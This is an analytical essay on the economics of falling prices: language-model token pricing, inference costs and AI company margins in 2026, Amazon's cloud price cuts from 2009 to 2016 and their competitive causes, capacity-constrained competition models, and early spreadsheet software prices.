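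Cached reads can be a small share of the bill. According to a breakdown on Willison's blog, Artificial Analysis spent $2,407 running its benchmark on Gemini 4 Argon, of which cached reads cost $264, or 11%. Output and reasoning cost $1,128, and storing text in the cache, which the example leaves out, cost another $897. A benchmark run has shorter sessions than a day of coding, so cached reads would be a larger share of a programmer's bill, but the saving from a cheaper cached rate depends on the type of work.

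### Cost per task, and why bills can rise

SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per completed task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. That is close to the 41% in the caching example, as one would expect if both models use about the same number of tokens per task. The 40% figure is Anthropic's own, published in a document meant to attract investors.

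Prices are harder to compare between sellers because models can use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Opus 5.5 is at least 60% cheaper per token than GPT-6 Astra for input, output and cached input. But running the Artificial Analysis benchmark at maximum effort cost $8,708 with Opus 5.5 and $5,324 with Astra, so Opus 5.5 must have used several times as many tokens. Opus 5.5 also scored higher. Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Astra and a lower cached input price, but it cost $13,129 to run and scored no better than Astra.

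How long a model is set to reason affects the cost of a task as much as the choice of model does. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, cost $0.04 per benchmark task at low effort and $0.25 at its second-highest setting. Meta's Muse Ember, which has the same list price for short prompts, cost $0.12 per task to reach about the same score as Haiku did at that setting.

Willison tests each new model by asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Input and output tokens cost 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. At high effort, the newer model's drawing cost $0.12, compared with $0.18 for the older model's. At maximum effort, it cost $0.89, compared with $0.63, because the newer model produced far more output. One drawing per setting is weak evidence of average costs, but it shows that a task can cost more even when token prices are lower.

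Agents make the divergence much wider. Suppose a developer gives Opus 5 a job with 40,000 input tokens and gets back 10,000 output tokens. The bill is $0.45, or $9 per million tokens. If an agent does the same job in many small steps and rereads 950,000 tokens of its own history from the cache, that adds $0.475. The average price falls by about 90%, to $0.925 per million tokens, but the bill about doubles.

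Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, cites a 13-fold fall in token prices over a year. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts agents' share of the platform's tokens at 79% in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, and the platform's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens over the year. If the 13-fold fall applies to OpenRouter, its customers used about 46 times as many tokens at a thirteenth of the price, so their total spending rose to about three and a half times its earlier level.

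Businesses noticed their rising AI bills before they noticed that token prices were falling. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that its customers' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold from January 2025 to January 2026. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' use. GitHub, which had sold its coding assistant Copilot for a flat fee, began charging by use, and customers were shocked by the cost of heavy use, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026).

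After the summer, spending stopped keeping pace with token use. Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September but spent about the same on them, which Kharazian told Phillips he was seeing "for the first time". Kedrosky found that spending on OpenRouter was also flat by late November, although Woolf's chart from Vercel shows spending still rising in October. Ramp also revises its spending figures substantially after publication. Its estimate of July spending per employee among the top 1% of firms rose from about $7,400 to $8,000 and then to $9,873 in successive releases, so later revisions may erase a month-to-month change of a few per cent.

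In October, token spending by Ramp's customers grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price fell by about a fifth. Those businesses must therefore have used over a quarter more tokens than in September.

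## Falling costs and new entrants in cloud computing, 2006 to 2016

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet. Cloud prices have a longer record than language model prices, and the two businesses have a similar cost structure. Every hour of rented computing uses machines and electricity, so the price can't fall to zero as it can for a copied program. Amazon opened its cloud business in 2006 and was the largest seller throughout the following decade. Hardware became cheaper year after year, but Amazon's customers received most of the savings in a few sudden price cuts.

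### What the providers sell, and why it became cheaper to supply

Amazon's main cloud product is a virtual machine, a slice of a physical server that works like a complete computer and is rented by the hour. Between 2009 and 2016 Amazon offered 55 configurations with different amounts of processor power, memory and disk space. Its database service adds database software to such a machine. Its storage service charges by the gigabyte per month. Customers can rent a virtual machine with no commitment (on-demand), pay in advance for a lower rate (reserved), or bid for idle machines on a spot market.

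The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing* describes steep falls over decades in the prices of the processing and storage behind these services. It also reports that the price of moving data across the internet fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to $0.02 in 2017.

Providers also kept their machines busier. A firm that buys its own server needs one big enough for its busiest hour, and it sits mostly idle the rest of the time. If a server costs $2,400 a year to own and run and works 20% of the time, each hour of useful work costs $1.37. A cloud provider can fill the same server with customers whose busy hours differ, and at 60% use the cost drops to $0.46. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate from the research firm IDC that the number of virtual machines per server in the United States grew nearly 12% a year from 2007 to 2013, almost doubling over the period. Amazon's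 spot market serves the same purpose by bringing in some revenue from hours when machines would otherwise sit idle.

Scale lowered costs further. By 2015 the largest internet and cloud companies were spending roughly $50 billion a year on equipment and buildings, enough to justify designing their own hardware. Google reportedly built servers and network equipment from components. In *Driving Compute Cost Down for AWS Customers*, a 2012 post on All Things Distributed, Amazon's technology chief credited the design of its data centres and the supply-chain experience of its retail business. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud arm, also cited lower power consumption in *Dropping Prices Again*, published the same month. Neither post gives a cost figure, so outsiders have had to infer Amazon's costs from its prices.

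### How much of the saving customers received

Hölzle (2014), who ran Google's technical infrastructure, complained in *Google Cloud Platform Live* that cloud prices had not kept up with falling hardware costs. He said hardware costs had fallen by 20% to 30% a year over the previous five years, while cloud prices had fallen by 8% a year. At 25% a year, hardware that cost $100 at the start would cost $24 five years later, while a $100 cloud bill would fall only to $66.

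This gap doesn't prove that cloud companies were keeping the difference. According to AIwire (2014), Hölzle acknowledged that the two rates should differ because a cloud also has maintenance costs. If hardware made up half the cost of a rented server and the other half never changed, a 25% annual fall in hardware costs would reduce the total by about 9% a year, close to the 8% fall in prices. Hölzle was also announcing a price cut at the time, so he had a reason to make the old prices look too high.

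A seller may pass on a saving even without a rival. Suppose the number of hours that customers rent falls steadily as the price rises and reaches zero at $10 an hour. A monopolist's most profitable price is then halfway between $10 and its marginal cost. With a marginal cost of $4 it charges $7, and if the cost falls to $2 it charges $6. It passes on half the saving because the extra business makes up for the lower price. Amazon's technology chief promised in 2012 that price cuts would continue "even without any competitive pressure". A monopolist could make that promise in good faith, but it would not pass on the whole saving.

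### Amazon's prices from 2009 to 2016

Byrne and colleagues compiled the most detailed record of what Amazon charged. They used the Internet Archive to recover Amazon's posted prices for each quarter, collecting 4,079 prices for rented servers, 5,340 for databases and 445 for storage. For servers and databases, they used the hedonic method to adjust for improvements in the machines. The quality of a gigabyte of storage barely changes, so they tracked its posted price directly.

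The server regressions explain at least 91% of the variation in prices. In the median regression, doubling a server's memory raised its price by about 55%, and doubling its processor power raised it by about 16%. A server running Linux, which is free, cost about 29% less than the same server running Windows, for which Amazon would have to pay a licence fee.

Byrne and colleagues set their server index at 100 in early 2009, and by the end of 2016 it was at 48.7. They report these average annual falls:

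| Product | Before 2014 | 2014 to 2016 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers (from 2009) | 5.1% | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Databases (from 2010) | 3.3% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| Storage (from 2009) | 12.1% | 25.1% | 17.3% |

Prices for all three products fell faster from 2014, but the declines were uneven. The server index was unchanged in 20 of the 31 quarters. It fell 28% in the first quarter of 2014, which accounts for nearly half of the total decline, and 13% in the first quarter of 2016.

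The server price index dropped sharply in the first quarter of 2014, then fell 5.0% a year to the end of 2016, almost exactly the same rate as before 2014. The whole acceleration suggested by the two server rates in the table therefore took place in one quarter. The reported averages also don't match the published index, which implies a fall of 14.5% a year from the end of 2013 to the end of 2016 and 8.9% a year over the whole period.

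### Were Amazon's rivals new in 2014?

Byrne and colleagues suspect that Amazon's large price falls were partly a response to competition. They date the change to 2014, when they say Microsoft and Google began posting cloud prices on the internet. Their 2017 draft had suggested that the falls were a response to competition, without the qualifier "in part". They had also collected Microsoft's and Google's prices but considered the results too preliminary to report, so they never tested the idea against those prices.

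Google and Microsoft had both announced prices for cloud services by 2009. Google published its prices for App Engine, a service for running web applications, in May 2008, and Perspectives' *Google Application Engine Changes* (2008) found them nearly identical to Amazon's. Microsoft's *Confirming Commercial Availability and Announcing Business Model* (2009) announced a price of $0.12 an hour for computing.

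Those early competitors put little pressure on Amazon. From early 2012 Microsoft matched Amazon's cuts within days, according to SiliconANGLE (2014), and in April 2013 it publicly committed to doing so. It was still following that policy in January 2014, when it lowered its storage prices to Amazon's latest level (*Announcing Reduced Pricing on Storage*). A promise to match protects the follower's customers but gives the leader no reason to cut prices first. It may even discourage the leader from cutting, because a cut that a rival will match within the week can't win many customers.

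Google's price for a rented server fell much more than Amazon's. Its standard machine, with one processor core and 3.75 gigabytes of memory, cost $0.145 an hour in June 2012 (The Next Web, 2012). In May 2013 it cost $0.132, while a similar Amazon server cost only $0.12 (SiliconANGLE, 2013). ADMIN Magazine's *Google Compute Engine Open for Business* gives $0.104 at the service's general launch. A further cut in March 2014 took the price to about $0.07, half the June 2012 level. Amazon's server price index had fallen only 12% between mid-2012 and the end of 2013. Google had published its prices before 2014, but that year they fell well below Amazon's.

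### The price cuts of March 2014

Google announced its price cuts on 25 March 2014, Amazon announced its own the next day, and Microsoft followed on 31 March. The Register's *When big biz is forced to compete* (2014) describes each cut as a reaction to the one before.

| Date in March 2014 | Seller | Cut in server prices | Cut in storage prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Google | 32% | about 68% for most customers |
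| 26 | Amazon | 10% to 40% (Linux) | 36% to 65% |
| 31 | Microsoft | up to 35% | up to 65% |

Andy Jassy, speaking for Amazon's cloud business, said that Amazon passes savings on to customers whenever it can reduce its own costs, according to TechCentral.ie. Microsoft, by contrast, said it was cutting prices to honour its commitment to match Amazon.

The storage cuts are the best evidence on whether lower costs alone explain Amazon's price cuts. AWS (2014) lists a new price of $0.03 a gigabyte per month for a customer's first terabyte, 65% lower than before, so the old price was about $0.085. Google had just announced a price of $0.026. Amazon's costs can't have fallen by close to 65% overnight. If Amazon could supply storage for $0.03 without losing money on each gigabyte, its marginal cost was no higher than that, and its Lerner index at the old price was at least 0.65. The new price could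 have been a deliberate loss, but Amazon lowered it further, and never raised it, in the remaining two and a half years that the study covers. Cheaper equipment had made a deep cut possible some time earlier, but Amazon didn't make one until Google's announcement forced it to.

This matches the two-seller example if Amazon had the better product and Google's costs were similar. Amazon could then charge no more than Google's price plus the value of its quality lead. Its new storage prices were 6% to 15% above Google's, so it evidently thought customers would pay a little more to stay.

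### New machines or new rivals?

The other explanation for the break in 2014 is that Amazon introduced a better range of servers around the start of that year. Byrne and colleagues attribute the 28% fall in the server index to this change. The timing also suggests that Google was not the only cause. Writing on Amazon's blog in January 2014, Barr announced new sizes in a recent server range, and from 1 February Amazon halved the price of some disk storage, two months before Google's big cut.

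The study's dating, however, makes it hard to separate the effect of the new machines from that of the price war. Amazon's March cuts took effect on 1 April, in the second quarter, but the server index doesn't move in that quarter. The study's storage prices fall in the first quarter of 2014, by 64.7%, 51.7%, 48.2%, 45.1% and 36.0% in five of Amazon's size bands, which match the April cuts to within a rounding error. (The study gives 6.7% for the remaining band, probably a misprint, since Amazon's figure was 61%.) The first-quarter data must therefore include April's prices. If the same is true for servers, the 28% fall includes cuts of 10% to 40% on Linux machines and 7% to 35% on Windows ones, which could account for most of it. Both explanations may be right, since a new server after the cut may have cost about as much as an old one before it.

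Amazon cut listed database prices by an average of 28% on 1 April, and the quality-adjusted database index fell 41% in the second quarter. A 28% price cut, combined with new machines that gave about 23% more for each dollar, would produce that fall. This suggests that roughly three fifths of the fall came from price cuts and the rest from better machines, though the split is approximate because Amazon's average and the index may weight products differently.

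The fall in early 2016 looks much more like an effect of new hardware. The server index dropped 13%, and the number of listed prices in the data rose from 220 to 298 as new machines entered. This time Amazon had moved first, cutting the listed prices of some existing servers by 5% in January. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft responded a week later with cuts of up to 17% on its newest machines.

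### Limits of the Amazon data

The index covers a single seller and gives every listing equal weight. The average buyer gained more than the index shows if customers moved quickly to the new machines in 2014, and less if they stayed on old ones.

The index also uses only on-demand prices. In March 2012, Amazon cut the on-demand price of a popular small server by 6% and the reserved price by 33%, although Byrne and colleagues' impression was that the two kinds of price tend to move together. For some high-memory servers, the cuts were 10% and 37%. In 2014, on-demand and reserved prices fell by similar percentages. Customers with reserved servers therefore saw larger falls before 2014 than the index records, so the index probably exaggerates the contrast between the slow early years and the sudden drop.

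Small quarterly movements in the index mean little. Only two of the 31 changes are statistically significant at the 5% level, presumably the two big falls. The index rose 3.3% in the first quarter of 2012, even though Amazon was cutting its on-demand prices. Each quarter's price change depends on the estimated value of memory, which swings from strongly positive to strongly negative between regressions.

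Amazon's own count of its price cuts can't replace a price index, because it covers every service Amazon sells and gives a 5% cut on some servers the same weight as a halving of storage prices. The count reached 19 by March 2012 and 42 in April 2014, and Fortune (2016) reported the 51st cut in January 2016. The pace rose from about three cuts a year before 2012 to about eleven a year between March 2012 and April 2014, then fell to about five. The busiest period began as Microsoft started matching Amazon's prices and Google opened its server business, which fits the competitive explanation. The server index fell by only about 11% from early 2012 to the end of 2013, despite nearly two dozen announcements.

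Coyle and Nguyen (2018), in *Cloud Computing and National Accounting*, built price indexes for cloud services in the UK and found significant falls both before and after adjusting for quality. In a summary of the research, Nguyen writes that quality-adjusted prices fell faster than listed ones, as Byrne and colleagues had found in the United States. Coyle and Nguyen also used Amazon's prices, so their work supports the American result but doesn't show whether other sellers' prices behaved in the same way or what caused the falls.

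### When a rival's price cut had no effect

Google cut server prices by a further 10% in October 2014 (Hölzle, 2014), and the following May it announced what it described as 40% cuts for many computing tasks (Darrow, 2015). Amazon's server price index didn't change after either announcement, staying at 56.15 for all eight quarters of 2014 and 2015.

Part of that stability may come from the data. The study has 220 server listings in every quarter from early 2014 to the end of 2015, a period when Amazon announced eight more price reductions across its services. The Internet Archive copies may have missed some changes, in which case the 13% fall in early 2016 includes price cuts that customers had received earlier.

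If the index is right, a cheaper rival forced Amazon to cut prices in March 2014 but not in the following year. Once Amazon had closed most of the price gap, a further 10% cut by Google may not have been enough to make customers leave.

Microsoft also played down price competition in September 2016, when its cloud executive Scott Guthrie told Fortune (2016) that "for the most part we're not competing on price". He said that two or three years earlier, customers' choices had depended more on the cost of a virtual machine or a unit of storage.

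## The falling cost of running a language model

The cost of inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, is easier for outsiders to estimate than Amazon's costs were, because chips rent by the hour and engineers can measure how many tokens a chip produces. A million tokens cost

hourly chip rent ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × 1,000,000

Utilisation is the share of each hour a chip spends on customers' requests. A chip that rents for $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second when busy makes 1.8 million tokens an hour at 50% utilisation, so a million tokens cost $1.67.

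| Rent per hour | Tokens per second | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1,000 | 50% | $1.67 |
| $3 | 2,000 | 50% | $0.83 |
| $4 | 1,000 | 50% | $2.22 |
| $4 | 2,000 | 50% | $1.11 |
| $3 | 1,000 | 25% | $3.33 |

Tokens per second here means the chip's total across all the requests it is handling, which is far higher than the speed at which any one user sees text appear. A large model needs several chips, and the rent is then for the whole group.

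DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published usage and cost figures for its service in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours in late February 2025, it used an average of 227 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost $87,072. The machines processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, so the average cost was about $0.11 per million tokens, counting input and output together. DeepSeek kept utilisation high by moving machines to research at night, when customers sent fewer requests.

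A DeepSeek machine processed about 73,700 tokens a second when reading prompts and about 14,800 when generating answers. At $16 an hour for the machine, that works out to about $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. More than half the input tokens came from the cache, so uncached input cost more than $0.06 per million.

### More tokens from the same chip

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a record of the conversation so far. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and PitchBook (2026) attributes the high price of output to it. Most techniques that have made inference cheaper either reduce how much the chip reads or spread each read over more tokens.

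One technique uses only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them divided among many small sub-networks called experts. A routing step picks a few experts for each token, so only 37 billion parameters are used. The saving in computing per token is smaller than the 18-fold cut Du counts, because that figure compares DeepSeek-V3 with a model that uses all 671 billion parameters for every token, and a conventional model of the same quality would probably have fewer. All the parameters must also stay in memory. At one byte each they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on an eight-chip H800 machine.

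Developers have traditionally stored each of a model's parameters in 16 bits. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits cuts the amount of data to read by half or three quarters. In *GPTQ* (2022), Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues rounded a 175-billion-parameter model to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. The rounded model ran about 3.25 times as fast on Nvidia's A100 chip.

Batching lets many requests share one read of the parameters. If a read takes a hundredth of a second, a chip serving one request at a time writes 100 tokens a second. If the chip costs $3 an hour and is always busy, a million tokens cost $8.33. With 32 requests in the batch, the same reads could yield up to 3,200 tokens a second, at $0.26 per million. Each request needs its own space in memory for the conversation, which limits the size of the batch. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large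 Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that existing systems used only 20% to 38% of that space for data. Their system divided the space into small blocks and served two to four times as many requests with the same delay. Larger batches make each customer wait longer, which is one reason sellers can offer a discount to customers who aren't in a hurry.

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, keeping them up to the first mistake. If the large model accepts each guess with a probability of 0.8 and the small model guesses four at a time, a pass produces 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The small model's guesses take some time, so the real gain is smaller. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) made Google's T5-XXL model two to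 three times as fast without changing its output.

Prompt caching reduces the computation needed for input. The seller stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when the customer sends the same text again. On the day DeepSeek measured, 56% of input tokens came from the cache.

Developers can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, which is known as distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3. One with 14 billion parameters, which fits on a single chip, scored 69.7% on a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. Unlike the other techniques, distillation gives the customer a slightly worse model, so it lowers the price of a given level of performance, but the large model costs as much to run as before.

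Newer chips read memory faster, but they lower the cost of running a model only when their speed rises by a larger percentage than their rent. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second and its successor, the B200, reads 8. If the B200 rented for one and a half times as much as the H100, and memory speed were the only limit, output would cost 37% less.

These gains overlap, so the total saving is less than the several hundredfold that multiplying them together would give. Speculative decoding needs spare arithmetic capacity, and a chip with a full batch has little. The 3.25-fold gain from rounding was measured against 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek-V3 already stores most of its parameters in 8 bits.

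### Cheaper tokens or thinner markups?

The price of a token can fall because it costs less to produce or because the seller accepts a thinner markup. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, connects the two:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The average price paid by OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September, according to Ramp. If the gross margin in March was 70%, the cost was about $0.35 per million tokens. How far the cost fell by September depends on the margin then.

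| Gross margin in September | Cost per million tokens in September | Fall in cost since March |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0.20 | 41% |
| 60% | $0.27 | 21% |
| 50% | $0.34 | 1% |

A 20-point drop in gross margin would explain nearly all of the price fall, even with no improvement in efficiency. Dividing the fall between cost and markup requires a good estimate of the margin at both dates.

Du tried to explain the fall in cost without data on margins. The paper attributes 103.7% of the reduction to productivity, meaning better software and model design, and −0.9% to chips. Du's data cover list prices, benchmark scores and training costs, but not the cost of serving a token. The paper treats the fall in price as a fall in cost and counts whatever the other factors don't explain as productivity.

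Suppose a seller's price falls from $10 to $1 while its cost falls from $2 to $0.80, and chip rents don't change. Of the $9 fall in price, $1.20 came from lower costs and $7.80 from a smaller markup. Du's method would attribute the whole $9 to productivity. Du's separate efficiency index has the same weakness, because it uses price as the input and a quality score as the output, so any price cut counts as technical progress.

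Other parts of the paper point towards markups. Du dates a change in the trend to May 2024 and attributes the faster decline that followed to competition, including DeepSeek's entry at $0.14 per million input tokens. The test picked the date with the strongest break, so its p-value of 0.005 overstates the certainty. Du also argues that OpenAI's o1, at $15 per million input tokens, carried a premium for market power because DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, at $0.55. But R1 may have been cheaper to run. DeepSeek's figures show that a reasoning model could be profitable at R1's prices. On the day it measured, DeepSeek would have taken in $562,027 if it had billed every token at those prices, for a gross margin of about 85%. Its actual revenue was much lower, because its website and app were free and its other model was cheaper.

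### What is known about gross margins

Gross margins of 40% to 50% on inference were widely reported in mid-2026, according to Evans's *Ways to think about token pricing*. These margins are calculated after deducting server depreciation or rental, but not training costs. They depend heavily on how long a server lasts, which Evans puts at perhaps five years, perhaps seven. For example, if serving costs $55 for every $100 of revenue, and $40 of that is servers written off over five years, the margin is 45%. Writing the same servers off over seven years lowers their cost to $28.60 and raises the margin to 56%.

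The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a higher estimate for Anthropic, according to an investment memo by Galileo Research (2026). It estimated that the gross margin on inference was 38% when annualised revenue was $9 billion, around the end of 2025, and over 70% when it had reached $44 billion. If that is right, the inference cost per dollar of revenue fell from $0.62 to under $0.30 within months. Ramp's average price was near its peak in this period, so customers had not yet received much of the saving. The memo is a second-hand source, and SemiAnalysis was estimating from outside the company.

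Anthropic has since disclosed much more in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company needs before selling shares to the public. It filed the statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The figures for 2026 are unaudited, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 58%, or $9.863 billion, in the third, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors. Sacra warns that these figures can't be used to calculate gross margins, because the spending also covers training and research.

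They do, however, put a lower limit on the margin. If Anthropic had used every chip to serve customers, 52% of revenue would have been left after paying for computing in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Any compute that went to training would make the margin on serving customers higher.

| Share of compute used to serve customers | Margin after compute, second quarter | Margin after compute, third quarter |
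|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |

SemiAnalysis's 70% figure fits the second quarter if about five eighths of the compute served customers. After the filing, the technology news site The Information published Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that 85% is the margin on serving customers, only about three tenths of the second quarter's compute could have served them. The lower limit ignores other direct costs. For example, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and any commission they charge could lower the reported gross margin.

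Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, was impressed that revenue per dollar of compute had risen from about $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08. That doesn't prove that serving became cheaper, because the ratio also rises when revenue grows faster than spending on training. For example, a company that spends $0.30 on serving for each dollar of revenue, plus a fixed $2.2 billion on training, earns $0.40 per dollar of compute when its revenue is $1 billion and about $2.04 when its revenue is $11.5 billion.

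Less is public about OpenAI. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models for paying users, had reached about 70% that October, up from 52% at the end of 2024. The measure excludes the cost of serving free users, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, many of whom pay nothing.

### Anthropic's price cuts in 2026

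Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue of $16.956 billion would have been about 3.5% higher. That effect is far smaller than the 22% fall that Ramp recorded for Anthropic's customers over about five weeks to early September. Ramp's average also reflects caching and moves to cheaper models, which Anthropic's figure doesn't count as price reductions, and the two figures may describe different buyers.

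Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15% over the same quarters. Adding the $600 million back to revenue and profit would have made it about 18%, so price cuts reduced the margin by at most about three points. The effect is smaller if the new models are also cheaper to run. Anthropic has said that Claude Opus 5.5 needs less compute to serve, so lower costs probably offset some of its price cut. Opus 5.5's rates for new input and output tokens were 20% below those of Opus 5. If its serving cost fell by the same proportion, the gross margin on those tokens did not change.

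Cached input prices are stronger evidence of thinner markups. Anthropic charged $1 per million cached tokens for its largest model in June and $0.20 in November. Unless Anthropic now sells cached input at a loss, supplying a million cached tokens costs it no more than $0.20. Either that cost fell steeply in five months, or the markup in June was around 80% of the price (a Lerner index of 0.8). Competition can quickly remove a markup of that size, much as it did with Amazon's storage prices in 2014.

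### When chips are short

A seller can have a high markup without a better product. In Bertrand's model, two identical sellers compete the price down to marginal cost, but only if each can serve every buyer. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, studied two firms that choose their capacity first and then their prices.

Suppose that at a price of P dollars per million tokens, buyers want 12 − P trillion tokens a day. Two identical sellers each have enough chips to produce 3 trillion tokens a day, at a running cost of $1 per million. At a price of $1, buyers would want 11 trillion tokens, but the sellers can supply only 6 trillion, so the price rises to $6, where demand matches supply. Neither seller gains by cutting its price, because it already sells everything it can produce. If one raises its price to $7, buyers want 5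 trillion tokens, the rival supplies 3 trillion, and the seller is left with 2 trillion. After running costs, it earns $12 million a day instead of $15 million.

If the same chips were divided among ten sellers, the price would still be $6, because total capacity would be unchanged. In a shortage, adding sellers doesn't lower the price unless they bring new chips.

Kreps and Scheinkman's main result is about how much capacity firms choose to build. If capacity costs $2 per million tokens, two sellers in this example would each build enough for 3 trillion tokens, and the $6 price would be twice the full cost of $3. Neither would build more, because extra capacity would lower the price of everything it sells. By the same reasoning, ten sellers would build enough for about 8.2 trillion tokens between them, and once they had time to do so the price would be $3.82.

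*Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1986) objected that Kreps and Scheinkman's result depends on which buyers the cheaper seller serves when it can't supply everyone. Kreps and Scheinkman assumed that it serves those who value the product most. Under other rules, firms tend to build more capacity and compete harder. The objection matters less during a shortage, because a price of $1 can't last when buyers want nearly twice what sellers can supply.

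### The shortage of 2026

Evans writes that AI companies have been short of computing capacity since 2022, and attributes the crunch in the first half of 2026 to a surge in demand from software development. Silicon Data's average token price nearly doubled between December 2025 and its peak in late May, then fell by more than half by early November. The timing suggests that scarcity raised prices in the spring, although a shift towards more expensive models could also have raised the average.

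Chips were still expensive in the autumn. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, half of its compute bill, on short-term capacity, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The premium can be roughly estimated from its accounts. If Anthropic had kept earning 2.08 times its compute spending, and had not lost the $600 million to price cuts, it would have needed about $8.4 billion of compute in the quarter, but it spent $9.9 billion. If expensive short-term chips explain the whole difference of $1.4 billion, the same capacity would have cost about $3.6 billion at multi-year rates, a premium of roughly 40%. The true premium could be lower if some of the difference came from using a bigger share of compute for training, or higher if serving became more efficient over the summer.

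At a 40% premium, the $3 chip in the cost formula rents for $4.20, and a million tokens cost $2.33 instead of $1.67. A seller has to produce 40% more tokens per chip to keep the cost per token the same. Anthropic's average price fell during the quarter even though the extra chips it was renting cost more, so the fall must have come from more efficient serving, more caching, a shift toward cheaper models or a thinner markup.

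The premium also means that Anthropic's average cost understates what it pays to serve an additional customer. Once a seller has used up its contracted chips, it has to rent more at the short-term rate. Much of the profit from scarcity then goes to the chips' owners, though a seller that locked in cheap capacity before the shortage keeps more of it.

Memory is part of the same shortage. According to PitchBook, companies building data centres are competing for high-bandwidth memory, which limits how fast a model can generate text. Expensive memory therefore raises the cost of output more than the cost of input.

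Sellers are now adding a lot of capacity, and Evans expects data-centre spending of a trillion dollars or more. Anthropic alone has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, an average of about $17.5 billion a quarter. Its compute expense in the third quarter was $9.9 billion. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to use its own dedicated data centres to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

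If total capacity in the earlier example doubled to 12 trillion tokens a day, it would exceed the 11 trillion that buyers want at $1. The price would end up close to $1 with ten equal sellers but not with two, because neither of the two could serve the whole market alone. If one sold all it could at $1, the other could charge the remaining buyers $3.50 and earn about $6 million a day.

Long contracts could push the floor lower still. The formula treats chip rent as a cost that a seller can avoid by running fewer chips, but a company that has signed for several years pays the rent whether the chips are busy or idle. The extra cost of using an idle chip is mostly electricity. In a glut, such a company gains from selling its spare capacity at any price above this extra cost, even if the price doesn't cover the rent.

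## How spreadsheets and word processors lost their price in the 1990s

Makers of office software never ran short of capacity as AI companies have, since each extra copy needed little more than disks, a manual and a box. Even so, Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet on the IBM PC, went on sale at $495 in January 1983 and still had that list price in June 1993. By 1997 the average spreadsheet brought its maker $47. Prices fell because Lotus lost its lead, as savings on disks and manuals were far too small to explain the drop.

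### Why cheap copies of 1-2-3 did not bring the price down

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis describe the market's history in *Major Markets*, a chapter of their book *Winners, Losers and Microsoft* (1999). The first successful spreadsheet, VisiCalc, cost $250. Lotus charged about twice as much for 1-2-3, which was outselling VisiCalc within a year because reviewers and buyers thought it was much better. Other serious competitors then set their prices close to Lotus's. Microsoft charged $495 for Excel when it launched on Apple's Macintosh in 1985.

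By 1985 several companies were selling clones of Lotus 1-2-3, such as VP Planner and The Twin, at much lower prices. The clones took little market share from Lotus. Business customers had written macros, small programs inside their spreadsheets that automated repetitive work, and many refused to move to a product that might break them. Lotus also sued its competitors, winning cases against two clone makers and forcing a larger rival, Borland, to remove a feature that ran 1-2-3 macros.

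Mayo and Young (1993), in *Product Strategies for Packaged Software*, an MIT master's thesis, estimated the dollar value of Lotus's market position. They collected 125 list prices of spreadsheets from 1985 to 1992, converted them to 1987 dollars and used hedonic regressions to relate price to the programs' features. Separate variables marked whether a program was made by Lotus, whether it used Lotus-style menus, and whether it had a graphical screen that showed the page as it would print.

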